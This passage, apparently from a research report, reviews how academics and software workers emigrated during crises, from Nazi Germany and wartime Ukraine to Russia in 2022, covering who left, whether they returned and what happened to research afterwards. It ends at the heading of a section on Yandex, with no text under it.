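Contacts had a much larger effect on where people went than on whether they left. Ten contacts is a lot, as the average academic had between five and six in each group. The figures on destinations are also weaker evidence than the 5 points, because the exemptions predict when someone left but not where they went. Colleagues might have chosen the same country for another reason, such as all speaking English. About 5% of pairs who had worked together in Germany later worked in the same subject and foreign city, compared with 0.3% of pairs who had not.

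### Which contacts helped

Recent colleagues who emigrated early raised a person's chance of emigrating about twice as much as earlier colleagues did. Ten more early émigrés among a person's colleagues in January 1933 raised the chance by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 points for ten more among colleagues from previous years. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Becker and colleagues suggest that recent colleagues knew more about a person's current work, or that émigrés could help only a few people and chose those they had seen most recently.

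Émigrés helped partly by vouching for people. Ten contacts added 15 points in the humanities and social sciences but only 3.5 in the natural sciences and medicine, where foreign universities already subscribed to German journals and could judge candidates by their papers. The effect was also much larger in subjects such as history, economics and mathematics, where people published rarely and at length. Contacts made no more difference to people with little reputation or no foreign experience than to others, and an employer could see both from a CV.

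Relatives helped too. The study counts as family anyone of similar age with the same surname who had emigrated early from the same city. Ten such relatives would have added about 4 points, but the average academic had fewer than one. This measure misses married sisters and everyone on the mother's side, so it probably understates how much families helped. The hundreds of other Jews who had left the same city early had no effect on academics, although other researchers found that they did influence German Jews in general. Presumably a former neighbour abroad could help someone find lodgings or ordinary work, but not an academic post.

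### Visas, posts and rescue committees

By 1945, 473 of the academics were in the United States and 246 in Britain. Both countries had leading universities, and many Germans already knew some English. Academics who spoke any foreign language were about 10 percentage points more likely to have emigrated by 1945 than those who spoke none.

America had no refugee policy, only annual quotas by country of birth. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Immigration to the United States 1933–41*, the German quota was 27,370 after the government merged it with Austria's in 1938. By June 1939 the waiting list held 309,782 people, enough to fill the quota for eleven years. Yet after 1930 the quota was not filled again until 1939, because applicants also had to show that they would not need public support, usually by finding an American sponsor.

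Professors could avoid the quota if they had a teaching job waiting. Laurel Leff, who has written a book on the refugees whom American universities turned away, told Inside Higher Ed that there was no limit on these visas, but only 944 people received one between 1933 and 1941. Officials required applicants to have taught continuously for the previous two years, so academics who lost their posts in 1933 and waited in Germany until 1936 to apply would normally be refused.

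Jobs were scarce after the Depression, and some American colleges refused to hire Jews. Leff found that refugees needed to be "world-class and well connected" and neither too old nor too young, according to The Nation's *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*. Even a good contact might have no position to offer. Becker and colleagues recount in a 2021 version of their study that Felix Hausdorff, one of the founders of topology, asked Courant for a research fellowship. Courant could not find one, and in 1942, facing deportation, Hausdorff killed himself.

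Rescue committees tried to create more places. In Britain, William Beveridge, director of the London School of Economics, and 40 other public figures launched the Academic Assistance Council on 22 May 1933, some six weeks after the civil service law. The physicist Leo Szilard had wanted a "University in Exile", but Beveridge thought it impractical and preferred to place people in existing universities, according to Kohn's *Nazi persecution* (2009). The council gave refugees grants and advice while they looked for posts in Britain or elsewhere. *22 May 1933* (2023), by the council's successor, the charity Cara, puts the money raised before the war at £100,000 and the number of academics helped at 1,500 to 2,000, which is only £50 to £70 each. Michael Cox, who has written about Beveridge's part in the council, gives a lower figure of at least 900, perhaps because he counts fewer kinds of help.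 He also describes opposition from doctors and dentists, who feared competition from refugees.

The American equivalent, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars, mainly gave grants to universities that took in refugees, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. The New York Public Library, which holds the committee's records, reports that about 6,000 people asked for help and 335, or about one in 18, received grants. The Rockefeller Foundation typically paid half of a refugee's salary and aided 303 scholars, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The two totals probably overlap, since the foundation relied on the committee to find permanent jobs.

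An offer did not guarantee escape. From 1940, the foundation awarded emergency grants to 89 scholars, of whom 52 reached America. The French historian Marc Bloch had visas for himself, his wife and four of their six children, but a new French law barred the two eldest from leaving, and he would not go without them. He stayed in France, where the Gestapo shot him in 1944.

The committee's success rate of one in 18 is far below the 81% of Jewish academics who had left Germany by 1945, but the two figures cover different people. The committee's applicants came from all over Europe and included members of other professions. Many applied after 1938, when far more people were competing for visas. Becker and colleagues studied people who held academic posts in Germany in 1933, more than half of whom had left within two years. Some of the committee's unsuccessful applicants must also have found refuge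 by other means.

### Ukraine after 2022

Ukrainian refugees had much less trouble entering other European countries in 2022, so the shortage of academic posts mattered more than visas. In *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility*, Hladchenko (2026) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for people who had published from a Ukrainian institution and then from a foreign one, to see where scholars resumed their careers. The number she found rose 27%, from 618 in 2020–21 to 782 in 2022–23. Publication records miss many moves, however, and the Ukrainian government put the number of emigrated scholars at 5,542.

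Universities accounted for most of the increase, and their scholars' leading destinations were Poland, Germany and Russia both before and after the invasion. Destinations changed more at the National Academy of Sciences, which runs separate research institutes. Moves from the academy to Russia fell from 34 to 19, while moves to Germany rose from 21 to 28. Germany, China and Poland all overtook Russia as destinations. The counts for Russia may be too high, because Hladchenko found that Scopus had wrongly listed some Ukrainian institutions as Russian.

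Poland's closeness to Ukraine made it attractive, especially to women with children who wanted to stay in touch with relatives back home. Interviews with Ukrainian academics in Poland also suggest that earlier ties with Polish colleagues mattered, which fits the German evidence. But Hladchenko did not measure personal contacts, and the countries Ukrainians moved to only partly matched those they had collaborated with most.

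The mix of subjects changed too. Among university scholars who moved, the share of physical scientists and engineers fell from over half to 39%, while the share in the social sciences and humanities rose from 17% to 20%. Ukraine's ban on most men leaving may partly explain this, since most engineers and physical scientists are men, but Hladchenko did not separate the data by sex. At the Academy, however, the physical sciences' share grew.

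Average citation rates did not differ significantly between those who moved before and after the invasion. But the share of movers with a paper in the most-cited tenth worldwide rose from 10% to 20% among university scholars, and fell from 13% to 12% among those at the Academy. In both periods the share was higher among movers than among scholars who stayed. These papers date from the five years before the move, so the figures indicate who left but don't measure how well people worked in exile.

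Governments, academies and foundations responded to the invasion with mostly temporary fellowships. Applications to Cara rose from 160 in 2020/21 to 1,105 in 2022, mainly because of the war in Ukraine and the Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan. Cara supported just over 200 fellows that year. According to Hladchenko, moves to Ukraine's neighbours grew partly because of the money those countries offered. Germany and Britain had plenty of short fellowships but few permanent posts, so a fellowship can determine where a refugee goes first without giving them a reason to stay.

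### Following the first to leave

Academics who left Germany in the 1930s also often moved on from the first country they went to. Between 1934 and 1945, 51 of them worked at Istanbul's university, more than at any other except Cambridge, but by 1945 only 36 were anywhere in Turkey. Many of those who settled in the United States had gone to Britain first.

Still, the first placements could affect many later ones. If the correlations in the table reflect cause and effect, sending one early émigré to London instead of Istanbul would have raised each former colleague's chance of ending up in Britain or America by about 8 percentage points, or roughly one more person among a dozen colleagues. Countries with posts and money ready in 1933 therefore probably also attracted some of the people who fled in 1938. The evidence that hosts' preparations mattered is weaker than the evidence on contacts,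 because the committees preferred eminent scholars, some of whom would have found jobs without help. Becker and colleagues nevertheless argue that even a short interruption, such as the American suspension of H-1B visas in 2020, can divert skilled migrants for years, because people who would have followed the first arrivals follow someone else to another country.

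## Do scientists who leave in a crisis come back?

Most scientists who leave in a crisis don't come back, as far as anyone has counted, and those who do usually wait until their country can offer them a career again. The more hopeful view that brain drain turns into circulation is based mainly on engineers who left Taiwan, India and China to study, not to escape danger.

### Engineers who went home

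In the 1980s Taiwan sent more doctoral students in science and engineering to the United States than any other country did, and many stayed. Saxenian (2001), citing a Taiwanese government agency, reports that 640 people returned in 1980, 2,863 in 1990 and 6,510 in 1994, the peak year. Many went to the science park at Hsinchu, where US-educated engineers had founded 110 of the 284 companies by 1999. Others, known as "astronauts", typically kept their families in California and flew to Taiwan once or twice a month.

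All this followed two decades of investment. The park was close to two expanding engineering universities and a public research institute that had acquired American chip technology. It offered returning emigrants tax breaks, good housing and places at Taiwan's only Chinese-American school, and they could raise venture capital locally. Saxenian concluded that emigrants go home for good only when the opportunities there at least match those abroad. Taiwan was also at peace, and most of its emigrants could come and go freely. The government lifted martial law in 1987, just as emigrants were returning in greater numbers, so economic growth may not fully explain why they came back.

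By 2000, Indian engineers ran 972 Silicon Valley technology companies, but residents of Bangalore told Saxenian that only "a trickle" of people had come back permanently. Emigrants complained of corrupt officials, unreliable electricity and dangerous roads. Of the 160,000 Chinese who studied in the United States between 1978 and 1998, about 30,000 (18.8%) had returned. China's boom then drew more people back, though most still stayed abroad. *Brain Drain to Brain Circulation* reports that in 2001, 98% of Chinese science and engineering PhDs were still in the United States five years after graduating. By 2011, the share had fallen to 85%.

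Returners may also get too much credit for these booms. Kenney, Breznitz and Murphree (2012), in *Coming back home after the sun rises*, point out that Philips was assembling chips in Taiwan by 1961, and that Acer was already six years old when Mitac became the first successful returner's company in 1982. In China, Lenovo dates from 1984 and Huawei from 1988, but Sohu, the first successful internet company founded by a returner, dates only from 1996. Emigrants did help before they came back. For example, Chinese entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley gave Acer and Mitac their first contracts for IBM-compatible computers. But a ruined country should probably start rebuilding before its emigrants return, rather than wait for them to do it.

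In *The new Argonauts*, Saxenian notes that Iranians and Vietnamese were among the largest groups of skilled immigrants in Silicon Valley but had not built business or professional ties with their home countries. Most were political refugees who did not want to go back, and neither country was stable enough for technology investors. Iran has continued to lose researchers. Stanford Iranian Studies estimates that the number of active scholars in the Iranian diaspora has grown tenfold since 2000, and attributes much of the growth to repression and bad government.

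### Germany after 1945 and Russia after 1991

Most academics who fled Nazi Germany did not return after the regime fell. Those who left in 1933 had by then been gone for twelve years. Many German universities were in ruins, and many of the people who had kept their posts under the Nazis, or taken over an exile's, still worked in them. The mathematician Richard Courant stayed at New York University. The philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno went back to Frankfurt around 1950 and reopened their research institute. They wrote about society, largely in German, so exile had probably harmed their careers more than a mathematician's. The physicist Max Born also returned, but only when he retired. These few cases are not enough to estimate a return rate, but they suggest that removing the cause of an exodus isn't enough to reverse it.

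Scientists who left Russia after the Soviet collapse were mostly free to go home, and their movements are better documented. In *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia*, Subbotin and Aref (2021) tracked everyone who published from a Russian address between 1996 and April 2020, locating them each year by the country that appeared most often on their papers. In 2000, for every 1,000 researchers in Russia, 21.4 left and 12.7 arrived, a net loss of 8.7. The gap then gradually closed. By 2014 Russia had a net gain of 1.6 per 1,000, and in 2018 it had a net loss of 1.5. Subbotin and Aref think "brain circulation" describes these later years better than "brain drain".

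Only about 28% of the researchers who left Russia had returned by the end of the period. Of all the researchers in the data, 2.3% had started in Russia and ended up abroad, while 0.9% had gone abroad and returned. Some of the others may have returned since, but the figure also omits most people who emigrated in the first years after the collapse, before the data begin.

Many of the arrivals were not returning Russians. About twice as many researchers moved from Ukraine to Russia as moved the other way, so part of Russia's apparent recovery was a loss to Ukraine. Of those who left Russia for the United States, 45.5% were in the most-cited third of all the migrants, compared with 21.9% of those who moved in the opposite direction. In the physical sciences, emigrants averaged 53 citations a year, immigrants 29 and people who never moved 10. Returners averaged 59, so some successful researchers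 evidently went home too, although a few very highly cited people can distort such averages.

Return rates also differed by field. Malakhov and Erkina (2020), whom Subbotin and Aref cite, found that most moves by Russian mathematicians between 2008 and 2018 were temporary. Yurevich and Aushkap (2018) found that the large majority of emigrants in computer and information science had not returned. Subbotin and Aref's own figures imply that about 56% of mobile researchers in computer science ended up outside Russia.

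The data end before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which must have affected both departures and arrivals. Software developers and others left Russia, while fewer researchers moved there from Ukraine's academy of sciences. Russia has therefore probably returned to a net loss of scientists, though the size of the loss is uncertain.

### A baseline from computer science

*GeoDBLP* (Hadiji, Kersting and colleagues, 2013) gives a baseline for how many researchers return when there is no particular crisis. It traced the careers of computer scientists through a database of more than a million authors that runs to early 2012. Of the 193,986 who had moved at least once, 29,398 (15%) had returned to the country of their first publication, taking eight years on average.

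The true return rate among emigrants was probably higher. Hadiji and colleagues counted moves between cities, so their 193,986 researchers include people who moved from Boston to Chicago and never left the country. They also recorded each workplace only once, so they missed anyone who went back to an old one. Wrong locations could bias the result in either direction, because the team knew the location for only about a tenth of the entries and used software to infer most of the rest from a person's co-authors and other papers. A wrong guess could create a move or a return that never happened.

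Hadiji and colleagues advise countries to approach their emigrants by about the seventh year, because after that they are unlikely to come back. This takes the eight-year average too literally, because the average covers only people who had returned by 2012. Someone who left in 2008 could be counted only if they returned within four years. The figures also predate the boom in industrial AI research, so they describe past returns and are not a forecast.

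### Paying people to return

China has tried hardest to bring its scientists back with money. Its Young Thousand Talents programme, which began recruiting in 2011, was for researchers under 40 with experience abroad. It offered a bonus of 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and the chance to apply for a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. By 2017 it had received 16,190 applications and selected 3,589 people, of whom 3,083 took up their posts, according to *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022). About 39% of those selected had earned their doctorates in China before going abroad.

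Shi, Liu and Wang (2023) compared 399 early recruits to China's Young Thousand Talents program with 73 people who turned the offer down, and found that those who refused were on average the stronger candidates. SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford, summarises the study in *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*.

| Before the offer | Accepted | Refused |
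|---|---|---|
| Publications a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The recruits were still good researchers who published more than about 85% of active early-career researchers with Chinese surnames in the United States, but few of them had a secure job to give up. Top researchers also preferred the West because they expected less "administrative intervention" there, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*.

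Shi and colleagues found that, after returning, the recruits published 27% more than similar scientists who had stayed in universities abroad. They also published 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that usually belongs to the head of the laboratory. Much of this second difference was due to funding and team size, and the ratio fell to 1.4 after allowing for them. Ash and colleagues compared recruits with similar researchers outside the programme and found that recruits' output fell for about three years and then recovered, leaving no overall gain after six. The studies may disagree because they used different comparison groups and Ash and colleagues included later recruits. Both found that returners took on more senior roles.

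The evidence is mixed on whether returners help their new colleagues. Ash and colleagues estimate that each existing member of a recruit's department eventually published about 0.6 more papers, mostly in good but not top journals. *Economic Incentives and the Quality of Return Migrant Scholars* (Jia and Fleisher, 2020) covers only leading mathematics departments, where the programme improved the quality of new hires but the output of existing staff appeared to fall. Mathematicians may have had less to gain because they don't need a returner's laboratory, but the studies don't settle this.

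Money doesn't remove every objection to going home. *Quest for Talents* (Fang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of skilled Chinese in the United States and Canada and found that those who worried about the rule of law, trade relations or a job for their spouse were less willing to return. Visa trouble in the host country may also push people home. More than 80% of the Chinese and Indian returners in a survey reported by Knowledge at Wharton said that it had not been important, but Wadhwa, who helped run the survey, doubted that they were right.

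### Making people return

The United States requires foreign students with a Fulbright scholarship to spend two years in their home country before they can return to work, although they can put off leaving for up to five years after their doctorate. *The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2012) compared 244 scientists who had held these scholarships with 244 other foreign graduates from the same departments and, where possible, with the same supervisors. The Fulbright holders spent 64% of the years after their doctorate in their home country, compared with 28% for the others.

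The obligation had the largest effect on people from poorer countries. Still, 23% of the Fulbright holders seemed never to have gone home, though some may have met the obligation through short visits. The comparison probably exaggerates the obligation's effect, because scholarships were not assigned at random and students determined to stay in America had good reason not to apply.

Forcing scientists to return can reduce their research output. In *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (2016), Kahn and MacGarvie found that scientists who had to leave for a poor country produced much less than they would have in the United States, while those who left for a rich country produced about as much. Countries with weak science still benefited somewhat. In *Do return requirements increase international knowledge diffusion?* (2016), Kahn and MacGarvie found that researchers in those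 countries cited papers by Fulbright holders, who were required to leave the United States, more often than papers by similar graduates without that requirement, mainly because more of the Fulbright holders lived there.

None of this is good evidence about refugees, because the United States can waive the rule for people who would face persecution at home. The rule can still apply to people whose country falls into crisis while they are away. The J-1 visa, which most postdocs hold, typically carries a similar obligation, according to the think tank IFP (2024). War alone doesn't count as persecution, so a postdoc from a country under attack might need other grounds for a waiver.

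### Will Ukraine's scientists go back?

Ukrainians abroad have kept closer ties with home than Iranian refugees did. In 2022 most of the exiled scientists in one survey were still working for their Ukrainian institution. *Countering Brain Drain Through Circulation and Linkage* uses the term "brain linkage" for contributions like this, which don't require a permanent return. Many also expected to go back. Of Ukraine's scientists, 18.5% had left, and an estimated 7% or so were permanently lost. The second figure included every emigrant who did not expect to return, so fewer than four in ten of those who left could have been in that group.

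Those answers date from the first year of the war. In peacetime, plans can be a good guide to what people later do, as they are for foreign PhDs in the United States. But Ukrainians also had to guess how long the war would last, and as of December 2026 it has lasted almost five years. Most of the exiles who had contracts in 2022 had them for a year or less, so they have since had to find other work or go home. A child who started school in Poland in 2022 has now spent over four years there. Intentions to return have probably weakened, though by how much is uncertain.

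Ukraine's exit restriction can also keep people from coming back. If a 35-year-old man who went to a conference in 2022 and stayed abroad visits his old institute, he may not be allowed to leave again. But most of the exiled scientists are women, who could at least visit.

If China's experience is any guide, Ukrainian scholars who never found a permanent post abroad will be easier to attract back after the war than those who did. Even the first group would be expensive to attract. The Ukrainian government has counted 5,542 emigrated scholars, and paying each of them China's $75,000 bonus would cost about $416 million, excluding research funding.

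## What happens to research after the scientists have gone?

Ukraine will have to repair institutes and replace scientists, and Germany's experience suggests that repairing the institutes will be easier. German and Austrian universities lost both scientists and buildings within about twelve years. The Nazis dismissed Jewish scientists from 1933 in Germany and from 1938 in Austria, and Allied bombing then destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War.

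Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing scientists and losing laboratories. These are usually hard to separate, because good scientists attract money for laboratories and good laboratories attract scientists. But the number of people a department lost in the 1930s depended mostly on how many of its staff were Jewish, and the damage to its buildings depended on where the bombs fell. Neither had much to do with how well its research had been going, so departments that lost little show roughly what would have happened to the others without their losses.

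Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10% of its physical capital. If output follows a bell curve, the first loss would move a median department down to about the 42nd percentile, and the second to about the 48th. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly fifty years later.

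Losing buildings might matter more in a poorer country. West Germany rebuilt its universities during a long economic boom, but a government without money might leave them in ruins. The effect of losing buildings is also a poor guide to the effect of losing the equipment inside them. The Max Planck Institute's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) reports that scientists who lost specialised equipment in fires, floods and explosions produced substantially less research and did not soon recover. Any field that depends on expensive machines may face the same risk, including AI, which depends on compute.

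### Why people were harder to replace

The departments that had lost scientists fell behind because they then hired weaker ones. A chemistry institute could rebuild after being bombed, but after losing its best-known chemist it had more trouble attracting other good ones. Losing a star did far more damage than losing an average scientist, and Waldinger attributes this to the stars' ability to attract other successful people.

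Some simple arithmetic shows how slowly such a loss can wear off. Suppose careers last 30 years, so that a department replaces a thirtieth of its staff each year, and suppose the average quality of the staff has fallen. Let b be the shortfall of new recruits as a share of the shortfall of existing staff. Then

next year's gap = this year's gap × (1 − (1 − b)/30).

If new recruits are as good as recruits were before the dismissals (b = 0), half the gap closes in about 20 years. If they fall short by half as much as the existing staff do (b = 0.5), closing half the gap takes about 41 years, and if b is 0.8, it takes more than a century.

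In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938. He found that having fewer good colleagues to talk to had no effect on the work of the scientists left behind, even when the departed colleagues had been outstanding.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that Waldinger found no loss of productivity among the co-authors whom Germany's leading scientists left behind, although co-authors do become much less productive when an eminent scientist dies. Doctoral students did suffer. Perhaps the established scientists who stayed lost good colleagues but also faced less competition for posts and grants. A count of their papers in 1938 would have shown little wrong, although the harm to students and hiring had already begun.

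### What the host countries gained

The Nazis dismissed 93 of the 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, and 26 of the 93 later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) uses patents to examine whether these 26 made American chemists more inventive. Chemists rely on patents more than most scientists do.

The US Patent Office sorts inventions into classes, and academic chemists from Germany or Austria had patents in 166 of them between 1920 and 1970. Émigrés to the United States had patents in 60 of these classes. The remaining 106 had patents by other German chemists but none by the émigrés. Moser and colleagues counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own.

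| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | Before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Classes with patents only by other German chemists | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The difference between the two changes is about 108 patents per class per year. After allowing for the age of each class, the amount of foreign patenting in it and agreements between companies to pool their patents, the difference falls to 75, which is still a 31% increase relative to the average comparison class. The increase was greater in classes where the émigrés had been more active. Classes with a single émigré patent had about 17 extra patents a year, too few to distinguish from chance, while those with three or more had 130.

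The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to take off in America, so Moser and colleagues predicted where they would patent from the classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. At that time, the chemists had no reason to choose a topic for its American prospects. With this method, the estimated increase rose to 71%. One reason may be that American employers kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. Du Pont, for example, rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish.

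Both estimates seem very large for so few people. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés had any American patents, yet 75 extra patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year. Some patents belong to more than one class, which inflates that total. Many younger German Jewish chemists also worked in the professors' fields, so the estimates partly reflect a larger migration. When Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue its own trend from before 1933, many estimates for individual years were no longer statistically significant. I would be surprised if the true effect were zero, but its size is very uncertain.

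Americans who were already working in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. The growth came from newcomers, most of whom had never held a patent in any of the 166 classes. It was also slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s. People who had patented with an émigré became especially active after 1940 and remained so through the 1950s.

American mathematicians fared worse when Soviet colleagues arrived. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the former Soviet Union after its collapse, and many of them settled in the United States. The two countries had developed different specialities during decades of isolation. Almost 20% of Soviet mathematics papers were on differential equations, compared with 5% of American ones, while Americans wrote far more about statistics. Americans who worked on differential equations therefore gained more new ideas and faced more new rivals than American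 statisticians did.

Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose topics overlapped with Soviet ones with those whose topics did not. The first group became less productive and less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weaker mathematicians in it more often moved to a lower-ranked institution or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own students did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked on Soviet topics did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains. Borjas and Doran (2014), in *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, add that many established Americans moved away from Soviet topics and that new PhDs avoided them. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer wrote, so the country's total output of mathematics did not clearly grow.

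### A fixed number of posts

In both the chemistry and mathematics studies, scientists already in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive. New American entrants joined the émigré chemists' fields in large numbers but avoided the Soviet mathematicians' fields. A limit on the number of posts could explain this.

Suppose a field has 100 posts and each holder writes two papers a year. Twenty émigrés arrive who each write three. If universities create 20 posts for them, output rises from 200 papers to 260. If the émigrés take 20 of the existing posts, it rises only to 220, and young people see fewer openings in the field. If journals have room for only 200 papers, published output does not rise.

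American mathematics in the 1990s was probably close to this last case. Chemists had more opportunities, because they could work in industry and the Patent Office does not limit the number of patents it grants. Arnold Weissberger and Gertrud Kornfeld both worked at Kodak after failing to find posts in Britain.

Differences between countries partly support this explanation. Borjas and Doran found that the effect on a country's mathematicians depended on how many émigrés it received and how much its mathematicians competed in international journals. But university jobs were also scarce in the 1930s, and 26 chemists were much easier to absorb than hundreds of mathematicians. Patents and papers also measure different things, so the fixed number of posts may be only part of the explanation.

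### Did the émigrés bring their ideas with them?

American mathematicians who lost jobs to émigrés might still have learned from them. In *Immigration & Ideas*, Ganguli (2012) tracked citations to Russian scientists' papers from 1980 to 1990 to test whether those who emigrated brought ideas to America. Few Americans read Russian, and the full text of Soviet papers was hard to get, so Americans might well not know of a paper until its author arrived. Ganguli matched papers by scientists who later moved to the United States with similar papers by scientists who did not, and excluded citations by the migrants themselves or by anyone writing with a Russian co-author.

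After scientists moved, American citations to their Soviet-era papers rose relative to the matched papers, but the increase was small and lasted only a few years. Migrants in the life sciences and chemistry spread their ideas more than migrants in physics and mathematics did. That fits the experience of the American mathematicians, who faced a lot of competition from the migrants and apparently got little help from them.

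Ganguli (2014), in *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*, also compared cities and found that citations to Soviet work in a field rose where migrants in that field settled, in the years they arrived. Most of the effect came from papers that were already influential, and papers that Americans could already read in translation spread more readily than others. The migrants may therefore have been most useful for explaining published work in person. Some of the extra citations could also have been a courtesy to new colleagues, so the increase may overstate how much Americans learned.

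### Losing contact without losing people

A country can lose access to foreign research even if none of its scientists leave. The outbreak of war in 1914 divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Foreign journals arrived late, and international conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central countries to punish them for supporting the war. *Threats to scientific progress*, a summary by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), dates the interruption to 1914–1926.

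Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, examined papers in 160 leading journals and found that citations to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so scientists probably left out the newer papers because they didn't know about them, not out of spite.

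Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on research by comparing scientists who had relied on the best work from the other camp with those who had relied on the best work from their own country. American biochemists had depended on foreign research, while American biologists had depended on research at home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all countries, scientists who had depended on the other camp also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific words that later appeared in patents.

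Most of the harm came from being unable to read a small number of outstanding papers. Losing access to the top 1% of research reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. Above-median scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the rest, no doubt partly because they produced more to begin with.

The war could have harmed research in other ways, but the results hold after allowing for differences between countries' camps and between fields. They also hold when chemists, many of whom were developing weapons, are excluded. Scientists who had relied on foreign work were not especially likely to die. The effect of a boycott is less clear now that papers cross borders in seconds. Iaria and colleagues think the main difficulty today is finding the important papers among the millions published, and a well-placed colleague abroad could help with that.

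### When emigration helps the home country

In ordinary times, such contacts seem to help. Batista and colleagues cite a study of changes in European mobility laws, in which each 1% increase in emigrants raised the home country's patent applications by 0.64% over the next two years. When African scientists trained in the United States went home, their colleagues published 12% more. But after the European Union expanded, some of the best-connected researchers in the new member countries moved to other EU countries, and the new members' cross-border scientific collaboration fell.

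A crisis weakens most of the ways emigration can benefit a home country. A war may close the colleges where people would have trained in the hope of a job abroad. Money from relatives abroad can pay for education or a new business in a stable country, but in a besieged city it is more likely to go on food and rent. Batista and colleagues expect people who flee conflict, recession or repression to invest less in firms at home, so the direct loss of skilled people may outweigh the other effects. In Italy, a one-standard-deviation increase in the emigration rate of young, skilled people after a recession reduced the creation of new firms by 4.8%. Academics, in any case, rarely finance companies or arrange trade deals.

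Companies can recover from losing educated workers. When Eastern European countries joined the EU and many of these workers left, labour costs rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%, but the effects faded as firms adjusted. German science departments, however, had not recovered after nearly fifty years. This may be because a firm can change its machinery or raise wages, while a department that has lost its reputation has little to attract the scientists who could restore it.

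Contact with colleagues abroad is probably the benefit most likely to survive a crisis, because it needs little money. It has survived for many Ukrainian scientists. But a government can still prevent it. Borjas and Doran recount that in the late 1940s, the security police summoned the Soviet professor Ya. Z. Tsypkin for a long interrogation after an American reader wrote to him about one of his papers.

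## How did software and AI workers move when Russia and Israel went to war?

Software developers left Russia within months of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the most active and best connected were the most likely to go. Technology workers have left Israel in smaller numbers since the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the wars that followed, and Israeli companies have gradually placed more of their jobs abroad. Most of these workers are employed by private companies, unlike the scientists in most studies of wartime emigration. The figures rarely separate AI researchers from other programmers.

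### Who left Russia

Many programmers publish code on GitHub, a website for working on software together, and give their location on their profiles. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) started with developers who had made at least 100 contributions to public projects in 2019 and 2020 and whose profiles gave a location in February 2021. In June and November 2022, he checked the profiles again for developers in Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and ten other countries in the region.

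| Where developers were in February 2021 | Number | New country by November 2022 | No valid location | Profile deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 11.1% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 16.8% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Ten comparison countries | 19,808 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Russian developers were about four times as likely to list a new country as developers in the comparison countries. The difference, about 8% of Russia's developers, is a cautious estimate of how many left because of the war. Unusually large numbers also hid their location or deleted their profile, and if all of them had left too, the figure would be 20%. Some surely stayed but hid their location because a Moscow address could put off foreign clients. Some who listed a foreign address may have done so for the same reason without moving, and others may have left in the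 year before the invasion. The Russian government estimated that up to 10% of IT specialists had left by December 2022.

The developers who left had made an average of 418 contributions over the two years, compared with 301 for those who still listed a Russian address. The medians were closer (204 and 171), so a few very prolific people account for much of the gap. Those who left also had an average of 3.6 collaborators in Russia, more than twice the average of 1.4 for the others. When Wachs removed them from the network of collaborators, it broke up far more than when he removed the same number of developers at random.

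Leavers were also more likely to have worked on a project with someone in another country (about 43%, compared with 24% of those who stayed). Of the leavers, 11.5% moved to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. This fits the evidence on Jewish academics in the 1930s. However, people who contribute to the same project may never have spoken to each other, and some leavers may have had an employer with offices in both countries.

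No country took more than 13% of the developers who left Russia; the United States took 12%, Germany 9% and Georgia 7%. Arrivals from Russia and Belarus nearly doubled Georgia's small population of active GitHub developers. Ukrainian developers moved little more than those in the comparison countries, but about 18.5% of Ukraine's scientists had left by late 2022. Ukraine's restriction on men leaving the country probably explains much of this difference, because around 90% of open-source contributors are men.

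### How Yandex split in two

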